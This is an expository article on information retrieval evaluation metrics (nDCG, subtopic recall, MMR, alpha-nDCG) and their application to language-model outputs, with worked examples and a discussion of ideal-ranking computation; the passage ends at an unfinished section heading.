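# Novelty and diversity metrics from information retrieval and their use on generated text

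## Ranked search results and repeated information

Novelty and diversity metrics score a list of search results by how well it covers the different things a person might want from a query, with little or no credit for a result that repeats an earlier one. Information retrieval researchers developed the main metrics in the 2000s. Others have since applied the same or similar formulas to language models, to count the facts in a generated answer, assess the documents a model read before answering, or measure how much a batch of answers to one prompt varies. Most of the vocabulary and assumptions still come from work on ranked documents.

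### Scoring a ranked list

A search engine responds to a query with a list of documents, ranked from most to least promising. To compare two engines fairly, researchers run both on a test collection. *TREC Lingo*, a glossary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines this as a set of documents, a set of topics (statements of what somebody wants to know) and the relevance judgements, which record which documents are relevant to which topic. The assessors who make these judgements cannot read a collection of millions of pages, so the organisers usually use pooling, in which assessors label only the top documents from every competing system.

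Much of this work happens at two evaluation conferences. NIST runs the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), where research groups try the same search task on the same data. Soboroff and Awad (2026) write in *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference (TREC 2025)* that its main goal is to create the infrastructure for large-scale testing of retrieval technology. NTCIR, its Japanese counterpart, first met in 1999 and concentrates on East Asian languages and English, according to Ruiz-Dolz (2026) in *NTCIR-19 2nd Call for Participation*.

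The simplest scores are precision and recall. Precision at rank k is the share of the first k documents that are relevant. Recall at rank k is the share of all known relevant documents that appear in those first k. If a collection holds 20 relevant documents and a system puts six of them in its top ten, precision is 0.6 and recall is 0.3. Neither score depends on the order of the top ten or on whether the six documents are barely or highly relevant.

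Järvelin and Kekäläinen, in *Cumulated Gain-Based Evaluation of IR Techniques* (2002), dealt with both problems. Assessors give each document a grade, say from 0 to 3, and the grade becomes the document's gain, G. A discount then shrinks the gain of documents further down, because a person is less likely to get that far. The sum is the discounted cumulative gain, DCG. Dividing it by the DCG of the ideal ranking, the best ordering obtainable from the judged documents, gives the normalised score, nDCG:

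DCG@k = G₁/log₂(2) + G₂/log₂(3) + … + Gₖ/log₂(k + 1)

nDCG@k = DCG@k ÷ (DCG@k of the ideal ranking)

Suppose a topic has only three judged documents, with grades 3, 2 and 0. The discounts at the first three ranks are 1, 1.585 and 2.

| Grades, in ranked order | Precision@3 | DCG@3 | nDCG@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 0 (ideal) | 0.67 | 3 + 1.26 + 0 = 4.26 | 1.00 |
| 3, 0, 2 | 0.67 | 3 + 0 + 1 = 4.00 | 0.94 |
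| 0, 3, 2 | 0.67 | 0 + 1.89 + 1 = 2.89 | 0.68 |

Precision is the same for all three orders, while nDCG drops sharply when the useless document comes first. The exact nDCG figures depend on the discount. Järvelin and Kekäläinen divided by the logarithm of the rank and did not discount ranks below the logarithm's base. Under their rule with base 2, the middle row would score 0.85. They noted that changing the base models a more patient or less patient searcher. A discount is therefore a simple user model, an assumption about how far a person reads before stopping.

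The ideal ranking draws on every page the assessors judged for the topic, whether or not the system found it. A system that misses an excellent page therefore scores lower, even if it orders the rest perfectly.

### The probability ranking principle

The textbook rule for ordering documents, the probability ranking principle, is to sort them by their probability of relevance to the user, estimated as well as the data allow. *Probabilistic Retrieval* (van Rijsbergen, 1979), a textbook chapter, reports that Stephen Robertson credited the principle to W. S. Cooper. Cooper also questioned the principle, and in response *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR* (Robertson, 1977) works out when it holds.

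The argument for the principle is that sorting by probability gives the best expected precision and recall at every cut-off. The expected number of relevant documents among the first k is the sum of their k probabilities, and no choice of k documents has a larger sum than the k most probable ones. The arithmetic is correct, but it counts every relevant document equally, whatever else is on the list. Before stating the principle, Van Rijsbergen sets out the assumption that the relevance of a document to a request is independent of the other documents in the collection. Robertson thought the major problem lay in this assumption, and concluded that the principle is not valid where its assumptions fail.

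Evaluation practice relies on the same assumption. Setty and Strötgen note in their course slides, *Diversity & Novelty*, that assessors typically label one query-document pair at a time. This procedure doesn't record what a searcher has already seen.

Suppose someone looks up the side effects of a medicine and gets ten near-copies of one good page, each on a different website. An assessor who judges each page separately will give all ten the top grade. Precision at 10 and nDCG at 10 are then both 1, since no list of ten can do better than ten top grades, and recall rises with every copy. Yet the person learns nothing new after the first page. *Probabilistic Models of Ranking Novel Documents for Faceted Topic Retrieval* (Carterette and Chandar, 2009) argues that five documents containing the same single piece of information are less useful than one document containing five, even though traditional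 measures give the five documents the higher score.

Real collections contain many duplicates. Bernstein and Zobel (2005), in *Redundant Documents and Search Effectiveness*, looked for them in two large crawls of US government websites and ran a user study to confirm that the pages their method flagged were equivalent in content. Of all the relevant documents that systems returned in one TREC task in 2004, 16.6% were redundant. Fröbe, Bittner and Potthast repeated the study in 2020 across three families of TREC tasks and found that evaluation practice had not changed. In the worst case, a system that filtered out duplicates could fall between 8 and 53 places in the rankings, depending on the task, because the scoring counted the removed documents as relevant.

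Clarke, Kolla and colleagues (2008), in *Novelty and Diversity in Information Retrieval Evaluation*, want the measure itself to account for repetition. They reject deleting copies from the collection as sweeping the problem under the rug. They have a point, because exact copies are only the extreme case. Two pages by different writers can state the same three facts in different words, and a duplicate filter will keep both.

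### Novelty and diversity

Clarke and colleagues use "novelty" to mean the avoidance of redundancy and "diversity" to mean the need to resolve ambiguity. Their example is the query "UPS". In late 2007, the top ten results from a leading commercial search engine included, in this order, the home page of the United Parcel Service, its tracking page, the Wikipedia article on uninterruptible power supplies, the UPS Store and the University of Puget Sound. None of these pages is more relevant than the others in general, and each is the best result for some group of people.

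Clarke and colleagues guess that the largest group of users is looking for the parcel company, the next largest for power supplies, and the smallest for the university. The power-supply article can still belong in third place, ahead of another page about the parcel company, because most people looking for the company will have found what they wanted by then. Those interested in power supplies may be the largest group still reading.

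An example with invented numbers shows the conflict with the probability ranking principle. Suppose 60% of searchers want the parcel service, 25% want power supplies and 15% want the university, and any page on the right meaning satisfies them. If there is room for three results, ranking by probability fills all three places with parcel pages. This list has an expected 1.8 relevant documents, but 40% of searchers find nothing. Showing one page for each meaning lowers the expected number to 1.0, but every searcher finds a relevant page. Expected precision is higher for the first list, at 0.6 compared with 0.33 for the second.

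That is a failure of diversity. Novelty depends on what a single searcher has already read. Someone who has opened the tracking form gains nothing from a second copy. A list can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Three pages about the parcel company, on prices, tracking and complaints, are novel but not diverse, because they all address the same meaning of the query. A list that alternates between copies of the parcel company's home page and copies of the university's covers both meanings but keeps repeating the same two pages.

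Carterette and Chandar use "diversity" more broadly, for a continuum of cases. At one end, a query such as "Michael Jordan" may mean the basketball player or the statistician. At the other end, everyone means the basketball player, and the results should cover different parts of his life and career. Clarke and colleagues would call the second case novelty.

Searchers also may not always want novelty. Clarke and colleagues concede that seeing a fact twice may make a reader more confident that it is correct. They also cite a user study by Xu and Yin, which suggested that people want more information on the subtopics they care about, rather than new information in general.

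### From Goffman to maximal marginal relevance

The objection to judging documents in isolation predates the usual statement of the probability ranking principle. William Goffman argued in 1964 that once a searcher has one relevant document, the value of the others may change. In the passage that van Rijsbergen quotes, one document may make another either more or less useful. Boyce (1982), in *Beyond Topicality*, distinguished being on topic, which does not depend on the other documents, from being relevant. Relevance does depend on them, because it depends on how much the searcher learns from the document.

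Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, turned the idea into a procedure, maximal marginal relevance or MMR. It builds a ranking one document at a time. At each step the next document is the one, D, with the highest value of

λ · sim(D, query) − (1 − λ) · (highest sim between D and any document already chosen)

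where sim is a measure of how alike two texts are and λ is a dial between 0 and 1. Suppose one page is already on the list. A near-copy of it has similarity 0.9 to the query and 0.95 to the page already chosen, while a different page has 0.6 and 0.1. With λ at 0.5 the copy gets −0.025 and the different page 0.25, so the different page goes next. With λ at 1 the penalty vanishes and the copy wins. Carbonell and Goldstein suggest starting near 0.3 to survey a subject, then rewording the query and moving to about 0.7 to focus. In their pilot experiment 80% of the participants chose MMR over a standard ranking for a search task, but there were only five participants, all undergraduates.

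MMR compares texts with each other, so it needs no list of meanings or facts. It is convenient for building a ranking but can't adequately grade one, because a page can use quite different words and still cover nothing a searcher needed. Later metrics use an external list. Subtopic recall, from 2003, is the share of a known list of subtopics that the first k results cover. Alpha-nDCG, which Clarke and colleagues introduced in 2008, is a version of nDCG in which each repetition of a fact earns less than the one before. Somebody has to write these lists, and the scores depend heavily on who writes them and how. Ambiguous queries were awkward from the start, and according to Clarke and colleagues, TREC would not have accepted "UPS" as a topic.

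### Generated text

A language model writes by repeatedly assigning a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word and picking one. When the pick is random, the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. Drawing answers this way is called sampling. Like a page of ten search results, ten samples from one model can all repeat the same information in different words.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds documents and a model then writes an answer with them as input. The TREC RAG Track has separate tasks for ranking passages, writing answers from a fixed set of passages that the organisers supply, and doing both. This lets the organisers tell whether a problem comes from poor search results or from poor use of good ones.

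An LLM judge is a language model that does the assessor's job, such as deciding whether an answer contains a certain fact. It is far cheaper than a person, but its mistakes directly affect the score. NIST's *Call for Participation* (2026) includes a new track, AutoJudge, for testing such judges. Participants submit automatic labels for systems that nobody has assessed yet, and the organisers later rank the judges by how well they correlate with the human assessments.

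"Coverage" can refer to three different things. If somebody types "UPS" into a chatbot that searches the web, a researcher can score the chatbot's answer by checking whether it mentions the power supply, the university and the parcel company. The researcher can also score the documents the search found by checking whether they include all three meanings. These two scores may differ, because the model can omit meanings that were in the documents or add ones it learned in training. A third option is to ask the model the same question ten times and count how many meanings appear across the ten answers. Ten identical answers that each name all three meanings would get full marks for coverage despite having no variety. A set of ten different answers could also score well if each gave only one meaning, although a person who asks once will see only one of those answers.

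## Subtopic recall

A student surveying the literature on machine learning needs documents that together cover the main approaches. In *Beyond Independent Relevance*, Zhai, Cohen and Lafferty (2003) called finding such a set subtopic retrieval. They proposed subtopic recall and two related measures to score it, then tested whether accounting for novelty gives better results than ranking by relevance alone.

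### Where the subtopics came from

Zhai and colleagues took their subtopics from TREC's interactive track, which studied people using search systems. They used 20 topics from three years of the track, all on a collection of 210,158 *Financial Times* articles from 1991 to 1994. One topic is the applications of robotics in the world today. It has 35 subtopics, including spot-welding, pipe-laying, a talking robot and robots that load memory tapes.

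NIST's *TREC-7 Interactive Track Guidelines* describe how assessors built such a list. Each searcher had 15 minutes per topic to save documents that together contained as many different "instances" as possible. The organisers pooled all the saved documents. A NIST assessor, normally the person who had written the topic, read the pool, listed each instance as a short phrase, and recorded which documents contained it. NIST then scored each search on instance recall, the fraction of the listed instances that the saved documents covered. Subtopic recall is the same fraction, computed on the top of a ranked list.

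The 20 lists contain between 7 and 56 subtopics each, and the averages are 20 subtopics and about 40 relevant documents per topic. Zhai and colleagues concede that the granularity of the subtopics is vague and subjective. One assessor might list "welding" where another would list spot-welding and arc-welding separately, which would change every score. The judgements are also binary, so a passing mention that satisfies the assessor counts as much as a full article.

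The list of instances is pooled from many searches, so it omits any instance that no searcher found, such as an overlooked application of robotics. Individual searchers missed many instances. In NIST's figures for the six TREC-8 topics, mean instance recall ranged from 0.17 to 0.53 and was lowest on the topic with 56 instances. Pooling gives a much fuller list than one person could produce, but nobody knows how complete it is.

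Zhai and colleagues also assumed that any document without a judgement covers no subtopics, which they call a strong assumption. The track's instructions make it more doubtful, because searchers were told not to save documents that only repeated instances they already had. Some articles that cover a listed subtopic probably never reached the assessor, and a system gets no credit for ranking them highly. The assumption is useless for newly generated text because no assessor can have judged it in advance, so somebody has to compare each new answer with the list of subtopics.

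### Recall, precision and cost

Subtopic recall at rank k, or S-recall, is

S-recall@k = different subtopics in the first k documents ÷ subtopics listed for the topic

Subtopic recall models a user who reads all k documents, values every subtopic equally and needs to see each one only once.

Raw scores are hard to compare between topics because they depend on how subtopics are spread across documents, not just on the quality of the search system. Suppose one topic has ten documents that each cover a single, different subtopic. Even a perfect ranking then has a subtopic recall of only 0.1 at rank 1. In another topic, each of ten documents covers one subtopic of its own plus the same ten shared ones. Ranking any of these documents first gives a subtopic recall of 11/20, or 0.55.

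Zhai and colleagues therefore compare a system with the best ranking possible for the same topic. Their subtopic precision, or S-precision, takes a level of recall r and asks how far down the list a person must read to reach it:

S-precision at r = fewest documents with which any ranking reaches r ÷ documents this ranking needs to reach r

Ordinary precision is the same ratio, computed for relevant documents instead of subtopics. If a system's sixth relevant document appears at rank ten, the system needs ten documents to return what an ideal ranking would return in six, so its precision at that rank is 6/10.

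Neither measure directly penalizes repetition, so Zhai and colleagues added weighted subtopic precision (WS-precision). Each document takes the reader b units of effort, plus a units for every subtopic in it, including subtopics the reader has already met. WS-precision at r is the least effort any ranking needs to reach subtopic recall r, divided by the effort the evaluated ranking needs. They set a and b to 1. When a is 0 and b is 1, WS-precision equals S-precision.

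The table below applies these definitions to four invented articles and six of the robotics subtopics. A 1 means the article covers the subtopic.

| Rank | Article | Spot-welding | Clean rooms | Inventory | Pipe-laying | Talking robots | Tape loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

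Subtopic recall is 0.67 at rank 1 and stays there at rank 2 because B adds no new subtopics. It rises to 0.83 at rank 3 and 1.00 at rank 4.

| Recall level | Documents needed (best / this ranking) | S-precision | Cost (best / this ranking) | WS-precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 1 / 1 | 1.00 | 5 / 5 | 1.00 |
| 0.83 | 2 / 3 | 0.67 | 7 / 12 | 0.58 |
| 1.00 | 2 / 4 | 0.50 | 8 / 16 | 0.50 |

In the middle row, B and D cover five subtopics with the lowest total, 3 + 4 = 7. This ranking needs A, B and C to cover five, for a total of 5 + 3 + 4 = 12.

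The cost formula assigns a higher cost to a relevant article that repeats old material than to an irrelevant one, which costs only b. If an article about football replaces B, subtopic recall and S-precision stay the same at every level, but the total cost falls from 16 to 14, and WS-precision at full recall rises from 0.50 to 0.57. The lower cost may be right for a reader who can dismiss the football article at a glance, but it is strange for a measure of search quality to reward this replacement.

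Later work also uses the name "subtopic precision" for other measures. *Result Diversification in Search and Recommendation* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) defines S-Precision@K as the number of subtopics covered divided by K. This is an average number of subtopics per document, so it can exceed 1. In the table above, it is 4 at rank 1 and 1.5 at rank 4. *Breaking Sticks and Ambiguities with Adaptive Skip-gram* (2015) describes a variant from a 2013 competition on ambiguous web queries, which divides the number of different meanings by the number of results, up to the first rank where recall reaches r. Neither version compares the system with an optimal ranking, so neither corrects for the difficulty of the topic.

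### Finding the best set

Both of Zhai and colleagues' precision measures require the best possible ranking. This is easy to find among four articles, but there are about 848 million ways to choose ten documents from 40 relevant ones. Finding the fewest documents that cover every subtopic is the minimum set cover problem, and finding the k documents that cover the most subtopics is the maximum coverage problem. Both are NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Zhai and colleagues' 20 topics were small enough to compute the fewest documents exactly for all of them, and the lowest cost for 19.

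The usual shortcut is a greedy algorithm, which takes the document with the most subtopics and then repeatedly adds the one that covers the most new subtopics. On the robotics table, it starts with A, which covers four. Adding C or D brings the total to only five, while C and D together cover all six. No ranking of these articles is best at both rank 1 and rank 2, because the best single article is not in the best pair.

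Greedy choice can't go very wrong on coverage, because coverage has diminishing returns. Article C is worth three subtopics to somebody who has read nothing, one to somebody who has read A, and never more than it was worth at the start. The mathematical name for this property is submodularity. In the definition that Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978), in *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, give, a function f on sets is submodular if, for any two sets S and T,

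f(S) + f(T) ≥ f(S ∪ T) + f(S ∩ T)

Here S and T are sets of documents, and f counts the subtopics a set covers. Coverage is also non-decreasing, since adding a document never removes a subtopic.

Suppose the best k documents cover M subtopics and the greedy list has covered C so far. Adding all k to the list would add at least M − C new subtopics. With diminishing returns, their separate gains sum to at least that many, so at least one of them adds (M − C)/k or more. The greedy algorithm picks a document that adds at least as many. Each step therefore closes at least 1/k of the gap between C and M, and after k steps the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of M. This fraction stays below 1/e, about 0.37, and approaches it as k grows, so the greedy list always covers at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best list of the same length covers. For two documents the guarantee is 75%, and the greedy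 pair in the example reached 83%.

*An analysis of approximations for maximizing submodular set functions—I* (Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher, 1978) is the standard source for this guarantee. Nemhauser and Wolsey then proved that no method that uses as little computation has a better guarantee for submodular functions in general. Trying every possible first document and continuing greedily from each raises the guarantee for ten documents from 65% to 69%, but the computation grows with the square of the collection's size instead of in proportion to it.

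Zhai and colleagues found that greedy choice does much better in practice than in the worst case. On the 19 topics where they knew the lowest cost, the greedy ranking's WS-precision was above 99.6% at every recall level up to 0.9. It fell to 84% at full recall, where an unlucky early choice requires extra documents.

The 63% figure applies to coverage with a fixed number of documents. The guarantee for the number of documents needed to cover every subtopic is weaker, and it worsens with the logarithm of the problem size. If an evaluator treats the greedy ranking as the best possible one, a system can score above 1. Greedy choice needs three articles to cover the robotics table, so a system that ranked C and D first would get an S-precision of 3/2. The ideal ranking in alpha-nDCG has the same problem.

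Diminishing returns also require that reading one document never makes another more valuable to the reader. Zhai and colleagues mention that some needs are best met by several documents together. For example, an article that explains a technical term may be worthless alone but add to the value of a second article by making it readable. Goffman allowed for this in 1964. A count of subtopics can't represent this effect, and the guarantee fails for any measure of value that does.

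### Novelty against relevance

A search engine has no list of subtopics, so it cannot run the greedy algorithm. Zhai and colleagues instead followed maximal marginal relevance and compared each candidate's words with those of the documents already chosen. They tried six measures of novelty. The most successful treats each word of a new document as coming either from the average vocabulary of the earlier documents or from general English, and estimates the mixture that fits best. The novelty score is the share from general English. It is near 0 when the earlier documents' vocabulary accounts for most of the new document's words.

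They then combined novelty with relevance by assigning costs to a reader's disappointments. If ρ is the cost of an irrelevant document divided by the cost of a redundant one, the next document is the one with the highest value of

P(relevant) × (ρ − 1 + P(new))

Suppose one page has a relevance of 0.8 and a novelty of 0.1, while another has a relevance of 0.5 and a novelty of 0.9. With ρ at 1.5, their scores are 0.48 and 0.70, so the more novel page ranks first. Raising ρ to 5 changes the scores to 3.28 and 2.45, which puts the more relevant page first.

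In an easier test, where the systems only reordered documents already known to be relevant, the combination beat plain relevance ranking at all but the lowest recall levels. The gain nearly vanished in the realistic test, which mixed relevant and irrelevant documents. The scores below are averages over 11 recall levels.

| Method | S-precision | WS-precision |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance only | 0.332 | 0.468 |
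| Relevance and novelty, ρ = 1.5 | 0.305 | 0.456 |
| Relevance and novelty, ρ = 5 | 0.339 | 0.474 |
| Relevance with an expanded query | 0.344 | 0.470 |
| System given the subtopic descriptions | 0.416 | 0.516 |

The best novelty method improved S-precision by 2.1% and WS-precision by 1.2%, and only at a setting where relevance dominates. With only 20 topics, this is weak evidence of any gain. Expanding the query with words from the top 100 results, which uses no novelty score, improved S-precision slightly more. Zhai and colleagues suggest that irrelevant documents score as novel because they share little with the relevant ones, so penalizing similarity moves them up the list. A comparison with the irrelevant documents removed from both rankings supported this explanation.

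The last row comes from a system that searched separately for each subtopic, using the assessors' descriptions, and then chose documents greedily. No real system would have those descriptions. Even with them, its S-precision was only 25% above the baseline, so knowing which subtopics to cover is not enough to identify the documents that cover them.

Yue and Joachims (2008), in *Predicting Diverse Subsets Using Structural SVMs*, got a larger gain on 17 of the same topics by training a system on documents with labelled subtopics. They kept only relevant documents and had each method choose five. The trained system missed 34.9% of the subtopics, weighted by how many documents covered each, compared with 47.2% for a conventional relevance ranker and 46.9% for random choice. Relevance scores evidently did not help spread the five choices over the subtopics, though this test left out the irrelevant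 documents that had caused Zhai and colleagues so much difficulty.

### Order, repetition and importance

Subtopic recall at 4 is 1.00 for the robotics table in all 24 possible orders, including those that put B first. *An Axiomatic Analysis of Diversity Evaluation Metrics* (2018) finds that subtopic recall fails several formal requirements on relevance, including priority, which says that moving a more relevant document above a less relevant one should raise the score. Computing subtopic recall at several values of k recovers some of the information about order that a single cut-off hides.

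Repetition affects subtopic recall only indirectly, because a repeat of B takes a place that another article could have filled. If C and D had already covered every subtopic, eight copies of B after them would not change subtopic recall at 10. They would not change S-precision at full recall either, since it would be calculated at rank 2.

Subtopic recall also weights all subtopics equally. Missing the use of robots in car factories lowers the score as much as missing the talking robot, even if nearly every reader wants the first and almost nobody wants the second. Yue and Joachims's weights are one remedy, but they measure how often newspaper articles mention a subtopic, which may differ from how many readers care about it.

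Subtopic recall also ignores length. Pasting all four robotics articles into one would produce a document with a subtopic recall of 1.00 at rank 1. The weighted measure doesn't prevent this, because it counts subtopics and documents but not words. It would give the pasted article a penalty of 7, lower than the 8 for C and D. Such documents are rare in search results, but a language model can write one on request.

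## Alpha-nDCG

Clarke and colleagues changed the gain in nDCG so that the score depends on order and repetition, which subtopic recall largely ignores. In alpha-nDCG, a document earns one point for each nugget, or small piece of information, that no earlier document contains. Each time a nugget reappears in a later document, it earns less than it did before. The parameter alpha (α), between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the credit shrinks.

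### From probability to gain

Clarke and colleagues derive the rule from a model of relevance. They keep the aim of the probability ranking principle but let a document's probability of relevance depend on what the reader has already seen.

Alpha-nDCG represents a person's information need u and a document d as sets of nuggets. A nugget is any yes-or-no property of a document, such as containing a certain fact about power supplies, having a form for tracking parcels, or being the home page of a certain university. A document is relevant if it contains at least one nugget that the person needs.

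Nobody can observe either set with certainty, so the model works with probabilities. It assumes that wanting one nugget says nothing about wanting another, and that containing one says nothing about containing another. The chance that a document is relevant is then 1 minus the chance that every nugget fails to match:

P(relevant) = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − P(nᵢ in u) · P(nᵢ in d))

For example, if a document certainly contains two nuggets and a reader wants each with probability 0.5, the document is relevant with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

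Without data on what people want, Clarke and colleagues assume that every nugget has the same probability γ of being part of the user's information need. To estimate the probability that a document contains a nugget, they use an assessor's judgement, J(d,i), which is 1 if the assessor decides that document d contains nugget i and 0 otherwise. They assume that a positive judgement is correct with probability α and that a negative judgement is always correct. They call this a crude approximation, but an improvement on assuming that assessors never err.

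Repetition enters when the reader moves down the list. The model assumes that a reader who has found a nugget has no further use for it. Suppose assessors have marked nugget i as present in r of the earlier documents. Each mark is wrong with probability 1 − α, so the reader has still not found the nugget with probability (1 − α)ʳ. The chance that the document at rank k is relevant becomes

P(relevant at k) = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − γα · J(dₖ,i) · (1 − α)ʳ)

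where r is counted separately for each nugget. Clarke and colleagues then replace the product with a sum, because the chance that at least one of several unlikely things happens is close to the sum of their chances. Every term in the sum has the same factor γα, which cannot affect comparisons between documents, so they drop it. What remains is the gain:

G[k] = Σᵢ J(dₖ,i) · (1 − α)ʳ

With α at 1/2, a nugget earns 1 on its first appearance, 1/2 on its second and 1/4 on its third.

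The sum approximates the product formula well only when γα is small, and otherwise it can rank two documents in the opposite order. Suppose one document contains one new nugget, and another contains five nuggets that have each appeared twice before. With α = 1/2, their gains are 1 and 1.25, so the repetitive document ranks higher. If γ is 1, the product formula gives them probabilities of 0.50 and 0.49, so the document with the new nugget ranks higher. If γ is 0.1, the probabilities are 0.050 and 0.061, which gives the same order as the gains.

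The sum also favours documents that contain many nuggets, because each nugget adds the same amount however many others the document contains. Under the product formula, an extra nugget adds less to a document that already has many, because the result is a probability and can't exceed 1.

The remaining steps, the discount by rank and the division by the ideal ranking's score, are those of ordinary nDCG.

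### The Norwegian Cruise Lines example

One topic in TREC's 2005 question answering track was "Norwegian Cruise Lines (NCL)". It came with six questions about the company, including what its ships were called, which cruise line tried to take it over in 1999, and what its private island was called. Clarke and colleagues used the topic's name as a search query and treated each question as a nugget. They ranked a collection of newspaper articles with BM25, a standard formula based on matching words, and looked up which questions each of the top ten articles answered. The last two answered none. The table shows the other eight, with α set to 1/2.

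| Rank | Questions the article answers | Gain | DCG | Ideal DCG | Alpha-nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a) | Takeover and one other, both new | 2 | 2.000 | 2.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 (b) | Takeover, for the second time | 1/2 | 2.315 | 3.262 | 0.710 |
| 3 (c) | Takeover, for the third time | 1/4 | 2.440 | 3.762 | 0.649 |
| 4 (d) | None | 0 | 2.440 | 3.977 | 0.614 |
| 5 (e) | Two, both new | 2 | 3.214 | 4.171 | 0.771 |
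| 6 (f) | Ship names, for the second time | 1/2 | 3.392 | 4.260 | 0.796 |
| 7 (g) | Private island, new | 1 | 3.726 | 4.343 | 0.858 |
| 8 (h) | One, for the third time | 1/4 | 3.804 | 4.343 | 0.876 |

The ideal order starts with a, e and g, whose gains are 2, 2 and 1. Article g answers only one question, but no other article answers it. If repetition were ignored, g would tie with b, c, f and h. Together, the first three articles cover every question that any article answers. Clarke and colleagues still rank the rest, because those articles probably contain useful information that the six questions don't cover, and because some judgements may be wrong. Articles b and f come next, followed by c and h.

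The actual ranking scores badly at rank 3 because two of its first three articles repeat the takeover story. By rank 8 it includes every useful article, so the remaining gap of 0.124 is due only to their order.

The penalty for repetition increases with α. When α is 0, repetitions earn full credit and the same list scores 0.83 at rank 3. The score falls to 0.65 when α is 1/2, and to 0.53 when α is 1, where repetitions earn nothing.

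None of the ten articles explains why Grand Cayman turned away one of the company's ships. This question doesn't affect alpha-nDCG because it adds nothing to the system's score or to the ideal score. Subtopic recall over all six questions, however, cannot exceed 5/6 on these articles. A high alpha-nDCG therefore means the system ranked the available documents well, even if they don't answer every question.

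### Two readings of alpha

In the derivation of alpha-nDCG, alpha is the probability that an assessor's positive judgement is correct. A second article about the same takeover earns credit because the assessor may have been wrong about the first. If alpha is 1, the first judgement is certainly right and the second article earns no credit.

Without the factor γα, alpha no longer describes the current document. It affects only repetitions, and later work often treats it as a property of readers. *MA4DIV* (2024), which trains a system to diversify search results, describes alpha as the probability that a reader gets the information about a subtopic from a relevant document. Under this interpretation, the assessor may be perfectly accurate, but the reader can skim past the information and need another chance to see it. *Sudden Death* (2019), on recommender systems, calls alpha the parameter that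 controls the penalty for redundancy.

Both readings of alpha lead to the same arithmetic but require different evidence. A researcher who treats alpha as accuracy would set it by checking a sample of positive judgements, while one who treats it as a property of readers would have to find out how often people take in a fact from a page that contains it.

Setting α = 0 makes sense only if α describes how readers respond to repetition. Zero then describes readers who never tire of it, and Clarke and colleagues point out that alpha-nDCG becomes standard nDCG, with the number of nuggets as the grade. If α is instead the accuracy of the judgements, zero would mean that every positive judgement is wrong, and their derivation requires α to be above 0.

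The accuracy reading handles exact copies poorly because it assumes that mistakes about different documents are independent. An assessor who wrongly finds a fact in one page will probably find it in a copy too. The copy doesn't correct the mistake, but with α at 1/2 it still earns half the credit of the original. This credit is a little easier to justify under the reader's account, since a reader may notice in the copy what they missed the first time.

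### The ideal ranking

Clarke and colleagues define the ideal ranking as the one with the highest cumulative gain at every depth. They argue that computing this ranking is NP-complete, so no fast method is known for it, just as none is known for finding the best rankings that subtopic precision requires.

Their argument starts from another hard problem, vertex cover. Given a set of points, some joined by lines, the task is to find the fewest points that touch every line. Each point becomes a document, and each line becomes a nugget that appears only in the two documents at its ends. With α at 1, the cumulative gain of the first k documents is the number of lines that the corresponding k points touch. The smallest k at which the ideal gain includes every nugget is therefore the size of the smallest cover, so a fast way to compute ideal gains would also solve vertex cover.

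This argument sets α to 1, but Liu, Chen and Yan (2026) proved in *When Greedy Is Sorting* that finding the best ranking is NP-hard for any fixed α above 0, even if every document contains exactly three nuggets and every nugget appears in exactly two documents. In such a collection, k documents reach the highest conceivable score only if no two of them share a nugget, and deciding whether k documents with no shared nuggets exist is a known NP-hard problem. The difficulty comes from overlap between documents. If each document contains at most one nugget, a greedy method finds the best ranking.

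Clarke and colleagues compute their denominator by greedy choice, taking the highest gain at each step instead of the most new subtopics. They remark that it computes the ideal gain exactly as long as no two documents tie for the next place. Three documents are enough to test this, with α at 1:

- A contains nuggets 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.
- B contains nuggets 1, 2, 6 and 7.
- C contains nuggets 3, 4, 5 and 8.

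Greedy selection ranks A first because it has five nuggets and the others have four each. B is second because it adds two new nuggets, while C adds only one. There are no ties in the ranking.

| Order | New nuggets at each rank | DCG@1 | DCG@2 | DCG@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (greedy) | 5, 2, 1 | 5.000 | 6.262 | 6.762 |
| B, C, A | 4, 4, 0 | 4.000 | 6.524 | 6.524 |

The remark is wrong. B and C share no nuggets, so together they beat the greedy pair at depth 2, although the greedy order is better at depths 1 and 3. No ordering is best at every depth, so these documents have no ideal ranking as Clarke and colleagues define it. An evaluator could divide by the best achievable score at each depth, but then no system could score 1 at all three depths.

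A lower α removes the problem in this example, because B then gets some credit for the two nuggets it shares with A. The greedy pair is the better one until α exceeds about 0.79. In other cases, greedy choice can still fail at α = 0.5. Liu and colleagues give one with three documents and nuggets of unequal weight, where the greedy score at depth 2 is 2.820 and the best possible score is 2.936. They also show that greedy choice can't fail with only two documents.

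Such failures were rare in the TREC web search judgements from 2009 to 2012. Liu and colleagues drew 26,700 small pools of documents from these judgements and computed the exact optimum for the top five places, with α set to 0.5. The greedy ranking fell short in 168 pools, or 0.63%. For complete queries, they calculated an upper limit on the ideal score. The greedy score reached this limit, and was therefore optimal, for 189 of the 198 queries. For the other nine, it fell short of the ideal by at most 1.65%. Correcting the denominators could not have changed the winner in any of the eight groups of systems they compared.

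This is good evidence that computing the denominator greedily did little harm at TREC. It is weaker evidence for other material, because 64.8% of the relevant pages in these judgements covered only one subtopic. Documents that each contain many nuggets, as long generated answers often do, overlap more and give a greedy method more chances to choose a suboptimal ranking.

The scoring program for TREC's diversity task, NIST's *ndeval* (2009), also uses the greedy method. One comment in its code describes this as a "horrible quadratic greedy approximation of the ideal result", and another describes it as working fine. The program breaks ties by document identifier, so the denominator can depend on how the documents were named. Clarke and colleagues proposed in 2008 that a system that beats the greedy ranking should get the score of an ideal result, but *ndeval* doesn't cap scores, so such a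 system can score above 1.

### A test on question series

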